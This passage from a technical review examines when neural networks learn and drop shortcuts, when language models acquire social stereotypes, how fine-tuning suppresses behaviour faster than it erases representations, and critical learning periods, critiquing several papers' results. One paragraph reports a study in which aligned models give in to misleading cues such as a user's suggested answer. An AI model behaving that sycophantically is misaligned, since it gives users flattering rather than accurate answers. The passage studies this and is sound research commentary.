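A network can also learn the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this when both features were "staircase" functions, which add up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. This is a problem for debiasing methods that assume an early checkpoint has learned only the shortcut.

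Even a shortcut nearly as hard to learn as the core feature delayed learning of the core feature. The delay changed little until the shortcut was right about 80% of the time, then grew sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With a limited training set, the delay often meant worse final performance.

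### How a shortcut slows down the core feature

Under the standard classification loss, an example pulls on the network's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the network has learned only the shortcut. The best it can do is to give a probability of 1 − m to the label that the shortcut indicates. Ordinary examples then pull with strength m and exceptions with strength 1 − m. Weighted by how common they are, their combined pull towards the core feature is

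(1 − m) · m + m · (1 − m) = 2m(1 − m)

Without a shortcut, p would be ½ for every example and the combined pull would also be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the pull towards the core feature by 4m(1 − m), as Qiu and colleagues derived. This factor is 0.36 with 10% exceptions, 0.19 with 5% and 0.04 with 1%. The exceptions provide half of the remaining pull, however rare they are.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) trace mathematically how a two-layer ReLU network learns a shortcut. The label depends on whether two of the d inputs differ (the core feature), and the shortcut is a single third input. At first both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about √d. Once the shortcut produces confident scores, the core feature almost stops growing.

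They proved that if the fraction of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases, the network reaches nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary examples and nearly 0% on exceptions. By then it has trained for about as long as it would have needed to learn the core feature without the shortcut. The theorem does not rule out the network learning the core feature later.

With a fixed share of exceptions, the core feature can catch up. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several neurons switched to it around step 500. For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the core feature takes to overtake a shortcut that has stopped growing:

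τ = ln(√g / w₀) / (2m(1 − m) · g), where g = ln((1 − m)/m)

Here τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and w₀ is the initial size of the core feature. If w₀ is 0.01, τ is about 13 with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%.

### A linear model in which reliance rises and fades

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved a model in which reliance on a shortcut rises and then falls. The data form two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. Each cloud has variance Δ in every direction and a centre at squared distance V from the origin. A fixed "teacher" vector labels each point by which side of a plane it is on. The "student" is a single weighted sum of the inputs, trained with squared error on a new example at each step.

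The shortcut is the cloud that a point belongs to. The teacher vector tilts slightly towards the line between the two centres, so most points in one cloud have one label and most in the other cloud have the other. In the main example, using the cloud alone gives the right label for 90% of points. The student learns the shortcut and the core feature on two different timescales:

τ_shortcut = 1 / (η(V + Δ))

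τ_core = 1 / (ηΔ)

where η sets the step size and time is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. The shortcut is faster because the data vary most along the line between the clouds, and gradient descent learns such directions first. With η = 0.5, V = 16 and Δ = 0.1, the two times are 0.12 and 20. For 1,000 inputs, that means about 120 examples for the shortcut and 20,000 for the core feature. The student first points almost exactly along the shortcut and then turns towards the teacher.

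However, the student keeps the shortcut. In the exact solution, its weight along the shortcut direction rises from zero to a final value and stays there. The cosine between the student and the shortcut rises and then falls because it also depends on the other weights. For example, if the shortcut weight stays at 0.1 while the weight on the core feature grows from 0 to 1, the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.1.

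Jain and colleagues also applied the model to groups of unequal size. If the two groups' labelling rules are similar, the student at first improves faster on the group with the larger variance. In the end it favours the group with the larger product of data share and standard deviation. They tested this with a two-layer network that detected whether handwritten digits were rotated. One group made up 10% of the images but had five times the contrast of the other. The products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the small group and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the large one. As predicted, the network did better on the small group early in training and on the large group later. The test tracked each group's loss and accuracy, so it does not directly confirm that reliance on a shortcut rises and fades in a real network.

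### Why the shortcut stays encoded

Qiu and colleagues measured the network's use of each feature by calculating how closely its answers followed that feature on balanced data, in which the shortcut is right only half the time. They measured encoding by training a linear probe for each feature.

When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the network's answers came to follow the core feature, but the probe could still recover the shortcut. The weights attached to the shortcut also stayed large, even with a penalty on large weights. When the shortcut was right only about 60% of the time, both the probe's score and these weights fell as the network learned the core feature.

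The loss helps to explain the difference. Suppose the core feature adds C to the score of the correct label. The shortcut adds S for ordinary examples and subtracts S for exceptions. The average loss is

(1 − m) · ln(1 + e^(−C−S)) + m · ln(1 + e^(−C+S))

When C is zero, the best value of S is ln((1 − m)/m). As C grows, the best S falls towards half of this value. With 10% exceptions it falls from 2.20 towards 1.10, and with 40% from 0.41 towards 0.20. Qiu and colleagues write that S goes to zero as C grows without limit, but minimising the loss at any fixed C gives an S of at least half its value at C = 0. A network can keep the shortcut without making errors. With 10% exceptions and C at 15, an exception still scores 15 − 1.1 = 13.9 in favour of the correct label.

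The shortcut can also persist because different neurons learn the two features, so the network can learn the core feature without overwriting the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that neurons that learned the shortcut early mostly kept it, while others learned the core feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations.

*Bias in Motion* and *Complexity Matters* are compatible because a shortcut can lose most of its influence on a network's answers and still be easy to read from the activations. *Bias in Motion* measured how much the shortcut contributed to the direction of a single weight vector, in a linear student with no hidden layer that could keep or lose a feature. *Complexity Matters* measured whether a hidden layer still encoded the shortcut.

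The division between neurons also explains why retraining the last layer works. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight on core neurons was 1.6 times that on shortcut neurons. When Qiu and colleagues retrained the layer on balanced data, this ratio rose to 57. Retraining on the original, biased data raised it only to 3.6.

Retraining improved accuracy most at early checkpoints, where the probe could already recover some of the core feature but the network's own readout still relied more on the shortcut. The gain is measured against the same checkpoint before retraining, so it does not show that an early checkpoint gives the best final classifier.

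### Can weight decay make a network drop a shortcut?

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay can make a network replace a shortcut with the core feature, and that the time this takes is predictable. They make three main assumptions:

- The network can fit the training data perfectly either with the shortcut or with the core feature.
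- Shortcut solutions have a larger squared weight norm, V_sc, than some core-feature solution, V_core.
- Training reaches a shortcut solution first.

Once the network fits the data, weight decay shrinks the weights on the same timescale as in some accounts of grokking, so the time to leave the shortcut is proportional to

ln(V_sc / V_core) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Truong and Truong predict that a network keeps the shortcut under weak decay, drops it after a delay under intermediate decay, and learns little under strong decay.

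The paper contradicts itself on the second assumption. It first argues that shortcuts need large weights because they concentrate the prediction in a few directions. It then argues that training reaches the shortcut first because it has the smaller norm, and repeats this when discussing language models. If the shortcut had the smaller norm, weight decay would favour keeping it.

The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own colour, and 95% of the training images had the border colour of their class. Truong and Truong trained a six-layer network for 200 epochs at seven levels of weight decay, then tested it on images without borders.

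| Weight decay | Predicted outcome | Squared weight norm | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Shortcut stays | Keeps growing | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Network drops the shortcut | Peaks, then falls by up to 22% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Network learns little | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The networks that should have kept the shortcut did at least as well as those that should have dropped it. Truong and Truong report that V_sc is at least three times V_core. With a ratio of three and the learning rate they used, the formula gives a delay of well over 500 epochs at λ = 0.01, so none of the networks with weak decay should have switched within 200 epochs. The delay should also have been proportional to 1/λ, but the correlation was −0.43. Truong and Truong explain this failure by adding the condition that the norm must cleanly separate the two kinds of solution, but they give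 no formula for the separation scores they report.

Truong and Truong use the peak in the norm to infer when the network dropped the shortcut. They did not measure this directly, and they report accuracy for the CIFAR-10 runs only at the end of training. Even measured throughout training, accuracy on images without borders could not show a switch, because a network can recognise objects on their own and still follow the shortcut when both are present, as Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network did. A better test is to put coloured borders around grey images. At λ = 0.1, where the network should have dropped the shortcut, its reliance on the border was still 0.7 by this test, compared with 1.0 for a network trained with borders that always indicated the correct class.

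Those perfect borders best fit the theory's assumptions, because either the border or the object alone is enough to predict every training label. When borders are right only 95% of the time, a network that uses them also has to memorise the exceptions. With λ = 0.1 and a norm ratio of three, the formula gives a switch after roughly 60 epochs for perfect borders. But after 200 epochs, accuracy without borders was 10.2%, about chance. The theory could explain this only if the norm ratio were much larger, and the paper does not measure it.

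The best support comes from a larger network, ResNet-18. Without normalisation layers, its accuracy on images without borders was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at weight decay of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. With batch normalisation, it was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. Intermediate decay was best in both cases, as predicted. But moderate weight decay often improves ordinary accuracy too, and the paper reports no comparable networks trained without borders. The norm also predicted accuracy poorly. It fell by about two thirds with both batch and group normalisation, but accuracy with group normalisation was only 50.5%.

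The other tests add little support. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to detect smiles, and blond hair was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, 88.0% and 87.0% from the weakest to the strongest decay, and never jumped as it would if the network had suddenly dropped a harmful shortcut. The norms of the CelebA networks trained with the weakest and the strongest decay differed by a factor of 37, but Truong and Truong describe this as the largest difference between shortcut and core-feature solutions.

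On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every level of weight decay. Truong and Truong attribute this to poor norm separation. A simpler explanation is that the networks never learned the core feature, so they could not switch to it however long weight decay acted. They were trained from random weights, and Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained this way on Waterbirds fail to learn the core feature.

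The paper says all its predictions hold for modular arithmetic, but leaves the details to a separate study. In that task, the network replaces memorised answers rather than a shortcut. The theory may therefore describe some cases of grokking, but these experiments do not show that it explains when networks drop shortcuts.

### What decides whether a shortcut lasts

A network may never rely much on a shortcut if the core feature is about as easy to learn, or if the network already encodes it. Pretrained image networks often encode the core feature before they are trained on a new task. Qiu and colleagues found that these networks relied little on the shortcut throughout training, for shortcuts of varying difficulty and strength.

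A network comes to rely less on a shortcut only if the training data contain enough exceptions and it can learn the core feature in the time available. Noise can prevent it from learning that feature. When Li and colleagues added random noise to their coloured digits, colour stayed dominant, although the noise carried no information about the label. In an idealised calculation, they show that a pattern becomes undetectable in the similarities between images when its strength β is below the noise level σ. Above that level, the squared cosine between the true and recovered patterns is 1 − σ²/β². This would be 0.94 for a shortcut four times as strong as the noise, while a core feature slightly weaker than the noise would be undetectable.

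Irrelevant inputs can also hinder learning of the core feature. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on data with a misleading cue, many irrelevant inputs, and a core rule that took three forms. With momentum SGD, freezing the first-layer weights for the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy on the rarest form from 55.6% to 84.9%, although the cue and the frequency of each form were unchanged. Freezing these weights also removed the Muon optimiser's advantage on this form. Fitting noise had therefore hindered learning of the core rule, in addition to the shortcut.

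Li and colleagues found that networks relied less on colour when trained with smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier. Their theory predicts that gradient descent favours shortcuts when each step uses the full training set, and core features when it uses small batches. But the theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature, and that each example mainly trains one of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does not test this prediction, because it requires very large batches.

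Even after the answers follow the core feature, a network may keep encoding the shortcut because it still slightly reduces the loss. In the formula with C and S, the pull towards using a shortcut that currently has no effect is

(1 − 2m) / (1 + e^C)

If C is 3, this is 0.038 with 10% exceptions and 0.009 with 40%. Weight decay has to overcome this pull to remove the shortcut, so the same amount of decay can remove a weakly predictive shortcut but leave a strongly predictive one.

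## When do social biases enter a language model, and does later training remove them?

Training does less to discourage social stereotypes in a language model than to discourage reliance on misleading backgrounds in a bird classifier. A language model is trained to predict the next word, so if the training text often pairs a social group with a trait, using that association lowers the loss. New text from the same sources contains the same association. Discouraging its use therefore requires either different data or post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

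### How researchers score a stereotype

Yahia and colleagues measured bias at more than 780 checkpoints. They followed OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights from the start of pre-training to the finished assistant, and a Pythia model with 1 billion weights through pre-training. They also compared ten PolyPythias runs and 25 models trained on different mixtures of text.

Their two main benchmarks consist of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering ten types of stereotype, and the part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 items covering four. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. One example says that Italy is known for being full of "lazy" people, and its partner replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The model doesn't write anything. The test computes the log-probability that the model gives to each sentence, divides it by the sentence's length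 in bytes, and counts how often the stereotype comes out ahead:

bias score = share of pairs with log P(stereotype) / bytes > log P(reversal) / bytes

A score of 50% means no overall preference. A tiny preference counts as much as a large one, and opposite preferences on different pairs cancel out.

An untrained network has no stereotypes, but it does not always score 50%. The untrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion. One likely cause is that each sentence's log-probability is divided by its length in bytes. Suppose an untrained network gives every token a probability of 1 in 100,000, and both sentences about Italy have ten tokens. Each sentence then has a log-probability of about −115. The "lazy" sentence has 45 bytes and the "diligent" one has 49, so their scores are −2.56 and −2.35. The "diligent" sentence scores higher only because that word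 is longer.

Yahia and colleagues also tested the models on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters throughout pre-training. The stereotyped answer is A, B or C equally often, so a model that always answers A would appear unbiased. The sentence pairs are therefore the study's only usable evidence about early training.

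### When the scores rise

Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the span of pre-training when the score rises most sharply, but they do not set a numerical threshold. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, they place this span within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training. The table gives the model's CrowS-Pairs scores in percent.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Untrained | Step 10,000 | End of pre-training | End of mid-training | Finished assistant |
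|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,677 | 46 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gender | 320 | 57 | 60 | 65 | 62 | 66 |
| Race | 508 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 71 |
| Religion | 111 | 21 | 34 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43 | 60 | 63 | 68 | 71 |

About two thirds of the overall rise had happened by step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training), well before step 130,000. In the separate early run with more frequent checkpoints, the score dipped to 44% at step 1,000 and reached 54% by step 5,000.

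Some of this rise does not reflect growing stereotyping. The religion score doubled but stayed below 50%, so on this measure the model moved from a strong preference for the reversed sentences towards balance. In Pythia, the race score fell from 44% to 26% by step 64 and returned to 50% by step 1,000. Pythia models learn little except word frequencies in their first few dozen steps, so the dip probably reflects which words are common rather than anything about race.

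The bias scores rose with language ability. Across the 40 pre-training checkpoints, their correlation with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 for StereoSet. Two measures that rise early will correlate whether or not they share a cause. The bias score also rose sooner than the LAMBADA measure, which had reached only about a third of its final value by step 10,000. Stopping training early would therefore lose much of the model's language ability without avoiding most of the rise in bias.

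The overall score hardly moved after pre-training, but between the end of mid-training and the finished assistant, the race score fell by the equivalent of 19 pairs and the gender score rose by the equivalent of 11.

### Associations in the training text

To test whether the preferences come from the training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word u and the trait word v occur within 40 words of each other. They used samples of each model's own training text and computed the pointwise mutual information,

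PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

and then the difference between the two traits in a pair:

ΔPMI = PMI(u, stereotyped trait) − PMI(u, reversed trait)

If "lazy" and "diligent" are equally common overall but "lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times as often, ΔPMI is 2.

At each checkpoint, they measured the rank correlation between ΔPMI and the model's preference across all pairs, after removing the effects of word frequency and sentence length. The untrained networks showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 it stayed fairly stable through post-training. Because this analysis adjusts for frequency and length, it is better evidence than the rise in the raw score that the models learned stereotypes from text.

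Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, found a similar link in text that a model wrote. They sampled Dolma, the training text of the first-generation OLMo model with 7 billion weights, and had the model write about each of 220 occupations. In Dolma, women were the majority in sentences about only 28 of these occupations. The model exaggerated the gender imbalance, which averaged 25 percentage points from an even split in the training text and 35 points in the model's output.

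These correlations don't show whether changing the text would change the model. Researchers tested this directly by swapping pronouns late in Pythia's training. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion weights and the same architecture and training budget, but trained on different data. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52% to 60%.

The effects depended on the type of bias and the source of the text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. In models trained on mixtures of two corpora, the CrowS-Pairs score moved steadily from one corpus's value to the other's as the proportions changed, but the StereoSet score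 did not.

Some of these differences could be chance, because the comparison includes only one run per recipe. Across the ten PolyPythias runs, which have 410 million weights each and differ in random seed, overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the larger models vary as much, a gap of 1.9 points between two runs is unremarkable. Keeping only the top 3% of a corpus, as ranked by a classifier for educational text, made a larger difference, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 59% to 52%, although the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points.

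Across the same ten seeds, the score for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences in particular biases, but the score is based on 72 pairs, so the 19-point range is a difference of 14 pairs. If each model had chosen at random, with a 57% chance of picking the stereotype in each pair independently, the standard deviation across seeds would have been 5.8 points, close to the observed 5.9. For gender, which has 320 pairs, the observed standard deviation of 1.3 points was well below the 2.8 expected from random choices, which suggests that different seeds mostly agree about the same pairs. Picking a good seed would also be an unreliable way to reduce bias, because the seed closest to 50% on one benchmark was not the closest on the other.

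### Tracing a preference before and after post-training

A stable score could hide a change in how the network produces it. Yahia and colleagues therefore looked for the activations that cause the preference, using StereoSet items about gender, race and profession. They measured the preference as the average difference between the log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and reversed sentences, in three runs:

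1. In the clean run, the model reads each sentence normally, and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the group word, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The share of the lost preference that returns is

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

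For gender in the smallest OLMo 2 model before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the first layer's activations at the group word in the corrupted run raised the preference to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the drop.

The assistant versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, gave similar curves across layers to their base models. Yahia and colleagues then inserted the clean activation from each base model into the corrupted run of its assistant version, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the recovered share differed by at most 0.024 from patching with the model's own activation. Each model could therefore use the other's representation of the group almost as well as its own.

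The strength of the preferences changed a little. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, though that fall could be due to chance. In all three families, the gender preference remained the strongest and the race preference the weakest.

Post-training barely changed the direction of the weight matrices, which helps to explain why so much survived. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the median similarity between corresponding matrices before and after post-training was 0.995 in OLMo 2, 0.987 in Llama 3.2 and 0.9999 in Qwen2.5. Models with such similar weights produce similar activations, so patching would probably transfer many other properties just as well.

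Tracing also explains only part of the preference. In the OLMo 2 example, adding noise to the group word reduced the preference of 0.241 by 0.096, or 40%. Some of the remaining 60% may persist because the noise didn't completely erase the group, but some probably has nothing to do with the group. A model can prefer "lazy" to "diligent" after any nationality because "lazy" is more common.

### What early acquisition implies for debiasing

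Yahia and colleagues measured how ordinary post-training affects stereotypes but tested no debiasing method at any stage, so their results do not establish their conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. A method designed to remove stereotypes could do more than ordinary post-training. For example, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that further training reduced the biased answers that an aligned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights still gave. Later training can also change how much a network uses something it learned earlier. Retraining the last layer of the Waterbirds network made it rely much more on birds that it had already learned to recognise.

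Better evidence supports the weaker claim that the effects of changes to pre-training can last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers varied how the pre-training text portrayed AI systems, then gave all the models the same post-training on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models pre-trained on more positive portrayals of AI still behaved better afterwards. The experiment did not examine social bias, and it does not show that later interventions fail.

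### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Fine-tuning can change what a model produces long before it changes what the model encodes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured the two separately in small transformers that learned an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and each symbol expands into a pair on the level below, giving 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms because they stand for the same symbol.

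After pre-training, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. Nothing explicitly penalised the three deleted ones. They then tracked three things:

- **Generation:** how often the network's own sequences used deleted expansions, which was about half the time at the start.
- **Representation:** how similar the final activations stayed when a deleted expansion replaced a permitted one in the context, with 1 meaning no difference.
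- **A linear probe:** whether a probe trained to recognise a symbol only from permitted expansions still recognised it from a deleted one.

The networks quickly stopped generating deleted expansions, first at the bottom level and last at the top. This took time roughly proportional to 3^(ℓ/2) at level ℓ, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom. The representations stayed almost unchanged until after orders of magnitude more training steps. In between, the networks almost never produced a deleted expansion but could still predict the right continuation when one appeared in the context.

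Luo and colleagues used the learning rate η to separate the causes of the two changes. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly η. After t steps, the weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second, so tripling the learning rate should make a directed change 3 times as fast and a random drift 9 times as fast. Suppression sped up as a directed change would, and the change in representations sped up as a random drift would. The loss thus pushes the network to stop using the deleted expansions, but the representations degrade because noise in the updates accumulates.

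Further tests by Luo and colleagues fit this explanation. When they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations faded on the same schedule. Pulling the weights strongly enough towards their pre-trained values preserved the representations without changing the speed of suppression. Strong weight decay made the representations fade sooner.

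The probe score can fall even if the network still encodes the information. The probe learns from permitted expansions only, so it would also fail if the network began to encode the deleted ones in a different direction. Relearning offers a separate test. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, resumed training on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted expansions were nearly back to their original frequency. They compared this count with the steps needed to train a new network from scratch.

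| Level | Fine-tuning stopped after suppression, before the drift | Fine-tuning stopped after the representations had faded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | Slower than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (top) | Faster, by the largest factor | Still faster |

The advantage at levels 2 to 4 suggests that much of the structure survived suppression. However, relearning already took longer while the probe was still close to perfect. This was because continued fine-tuning made the deleted expansions less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. Relearning time therefore depends on both how strongly a network suppresses a behaviour and how much of the representation it has lost. These times also come from a single seed.

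The delay was shorter in a model of real language. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100. A model retrained on both languages from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, while one retrained from step 1,000 or later took far longer. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting, this delay appeared only in some cases.

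None of these experiments involved stereotypes. If stereotypes behave the same way, a model could stop producing them after brief fine-tuning but still encode the associations, and a little further training could make it produce them again.

Post-training can also create a bias that the earlier model barely shows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied the tendency to give in to misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. Aligned models had an internal direction that affected this behaviour. The researchers tested whether the base models' activations on the same prompts could predict when the aligned model would give in. On average over five kinds of cue, these predictions were barely better than chance.

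### Sentence pairs and written stories

Post-training seems to change bias much more when researchers measure it in text the models write. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the base model under-represented women in most occupations, and the version trained on both example answers and preferences over-represented them. Women still appeared less often in traditionally male jobs than in others.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found the same pattern in the OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights. They had the model write a short narrative about a person with a given occupation and education, then used a second model to determine the character's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement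 learning. Tripling the odds raises a share of 50% to 75%, but a share of 1% only to about 3%. The model can therefore write about many more women overall while still making almost all carpenters men.

Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later models received an instruction. The later stages all used the same prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first of these stages to the last, with overlapping margins of error. The example answers do not obviously explain the shift. Words for women were 7.7% more common in them than words for men, but mentions of the study's 15 occupations were mostly male.

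Yahia and colleagues' nearly flat scores do not directly contradict these large shifts, because the two results come from different models and different kinds of test. A sentence-pair benchmark scores isolated sentences that someone else wrote, whereas a story depends on how the model responds to a request. Thaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias measures based on a model's internal associations did not reliably predict its behaviour in applications.

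Neither kind of test measures the representation directly. A model that gives both sentences of a pair the same probability could still encode the stereotype, just as a network can encode a background that it no longer uses. A strong preference for one sentence could come from word frequency or sentence length instead. The tracing experiments come closer because they examine activations, but they still measure effects on the same sentence preferences. A more direct test would apply a probe for the association between groups and traits to successive checkpoints, with the untrained network as a baseline, to see when the model starts to encode a stereotype and whether post-training removes it.

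## Does it matter when training is disturbed or corrected?

Checkpoints can show when a representation changed, but not whether the same data or correction would have had a different effect at another time. To test this, researchers alter training for a limited span, vary when that span starts or ends, and compare the resulting networks.

### Blurred images early in training

The best-known experiments of this kind borrow the idea of a critical period from biology. A kitten that has one eye covered during an early critical period can permanently lose vision in that eye, while the same treatment later does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar period in networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They blurred the images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys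 fine detail. They trained each network on blurred images for a varying number of epochs and then on the sharp originals for 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

Achille and colleagues trained networks on images that were blurred from the start of training. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than normal, up to about three times as high. To find when the network was most sensitive, they also blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, when a normally trained network is still improving quickly. Blurring late in training had little or no effect.

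Other disturbances did less harm than blurring. Turning the images upside down or shuffling which label meant which class had no lasting effect, and replacing the images with random noise did some damage. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail. Upside-down images still have fine detail, so a network trained on them has less to relearn.

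To see what the blur changed inside the network, they measured Fisher information, which estimates how strongly small changes in the weights would affect the output:

F = average of |slopes of log p(y | x) in the weights|²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and y is drawn at random from those probabilities. In normal training, F rose quickly and then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell with F. The middle layers normally had the largest share of F, but after 100 epochs of training on blurred images the later layers did, and this hardly changed during training on sharp images. F describes weights rather than activations, so this is only indirect evidence that the middle layers failed to develop their usual features.

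### Competition in a linear network

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), which they cite, found that early disturbances to one of two input pathways affected both the representation and the behaviour of a nonlinear network. Their linear version also has two pathways, a and b, each a stack of D linear layers, and the network adds their outputs.

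As in the simpler linear network of Saxe and colleagues, each pattern in the data has a strength s. Let K_a and K_b be the amounts of the pattern that the two pathways have learned. If all layers in a pathway start with equal weights, the equations reduce to

τ dK_a/dt = D · K_a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − K_a − K_b)

and the same for b, with K_b in place of K_a before the bracket. The bracket is the part of the pattern that the network still gets wrong. Both pathways learn from this one error, so whatever a learns leaves less for b to learn.

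Suppose s is 1, both pathways start at 0.001, and b's weights are frozen until K_a reaches 0.1. With two layers per pathway, both amounts then grow by the same percentage at each moment, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1 and b ends with about 1% of the pattern. With three layers, the larger amount grows by a larger percentage, so b ends with only about 0.14%. Kleinman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that early deficits had larger effects in deeper networks.

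The timing matters because the error disappears once the network has learned the pattern, so freezing b after that changes nothing. In simulations with several patterns, freezing b midway affected only the patterns the network had not yet learned. Networks with tanh or ReLU nonlinearities behaved similarly.

In this model, the disturbance permanently changes where the network represents a pattern, but the finished network computes the same function. To study lasting damage to performance, Kleinman and colleagues used a second task, filling in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. The table had rank 5, meaning five patterns were enough to build it. A three-layer linear network trained first on a more complex table of rank 10, then on the rank-5 table for 30,000 epochs.

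With 2,000 known entries, a long first phase worsened the final predictions of missing entries. Many different tables fit the known entries, so the network kept extra patterns from the first table. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the first phase caused no lasting harm, and with 4,000 the network ended with exactly five patterns. Starting from a simpler table also did no harm. An unsuitable start therefore does lasting damage only when the later data also fit a wrong solution.

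### What "permanent" means

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could overcome the effects of an early deficit. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blurred-image experiment with an 18-layer network and found a similar lasting drop in accuracy. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value at the end of the blurred phase, the drop almost disappeared. Pawlak calls this remedy a cyclic learning rate, one that rises again after falling.

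Resetting the learning rate let the network catch up completely after another kind of poor start, in which it first trained on only 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. Without a reset, this start did even more damage than blurring. Resetting to a learning rate lower than the one the schedule had reached made the final accuracy worse.

The original learning rate schedule helps to explain these results. In the main experiment by Achille and colleagues, the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs on blurred images it was about 0.0024. Over the next 160 epochs, on sharp images, the learning rates summed to about 0.08, compared with 1.65 for a network that saw sharp images from the start. Both networks had the same number of epochs on sharp images, but the one that started on blurred images could change its weights much less during them.

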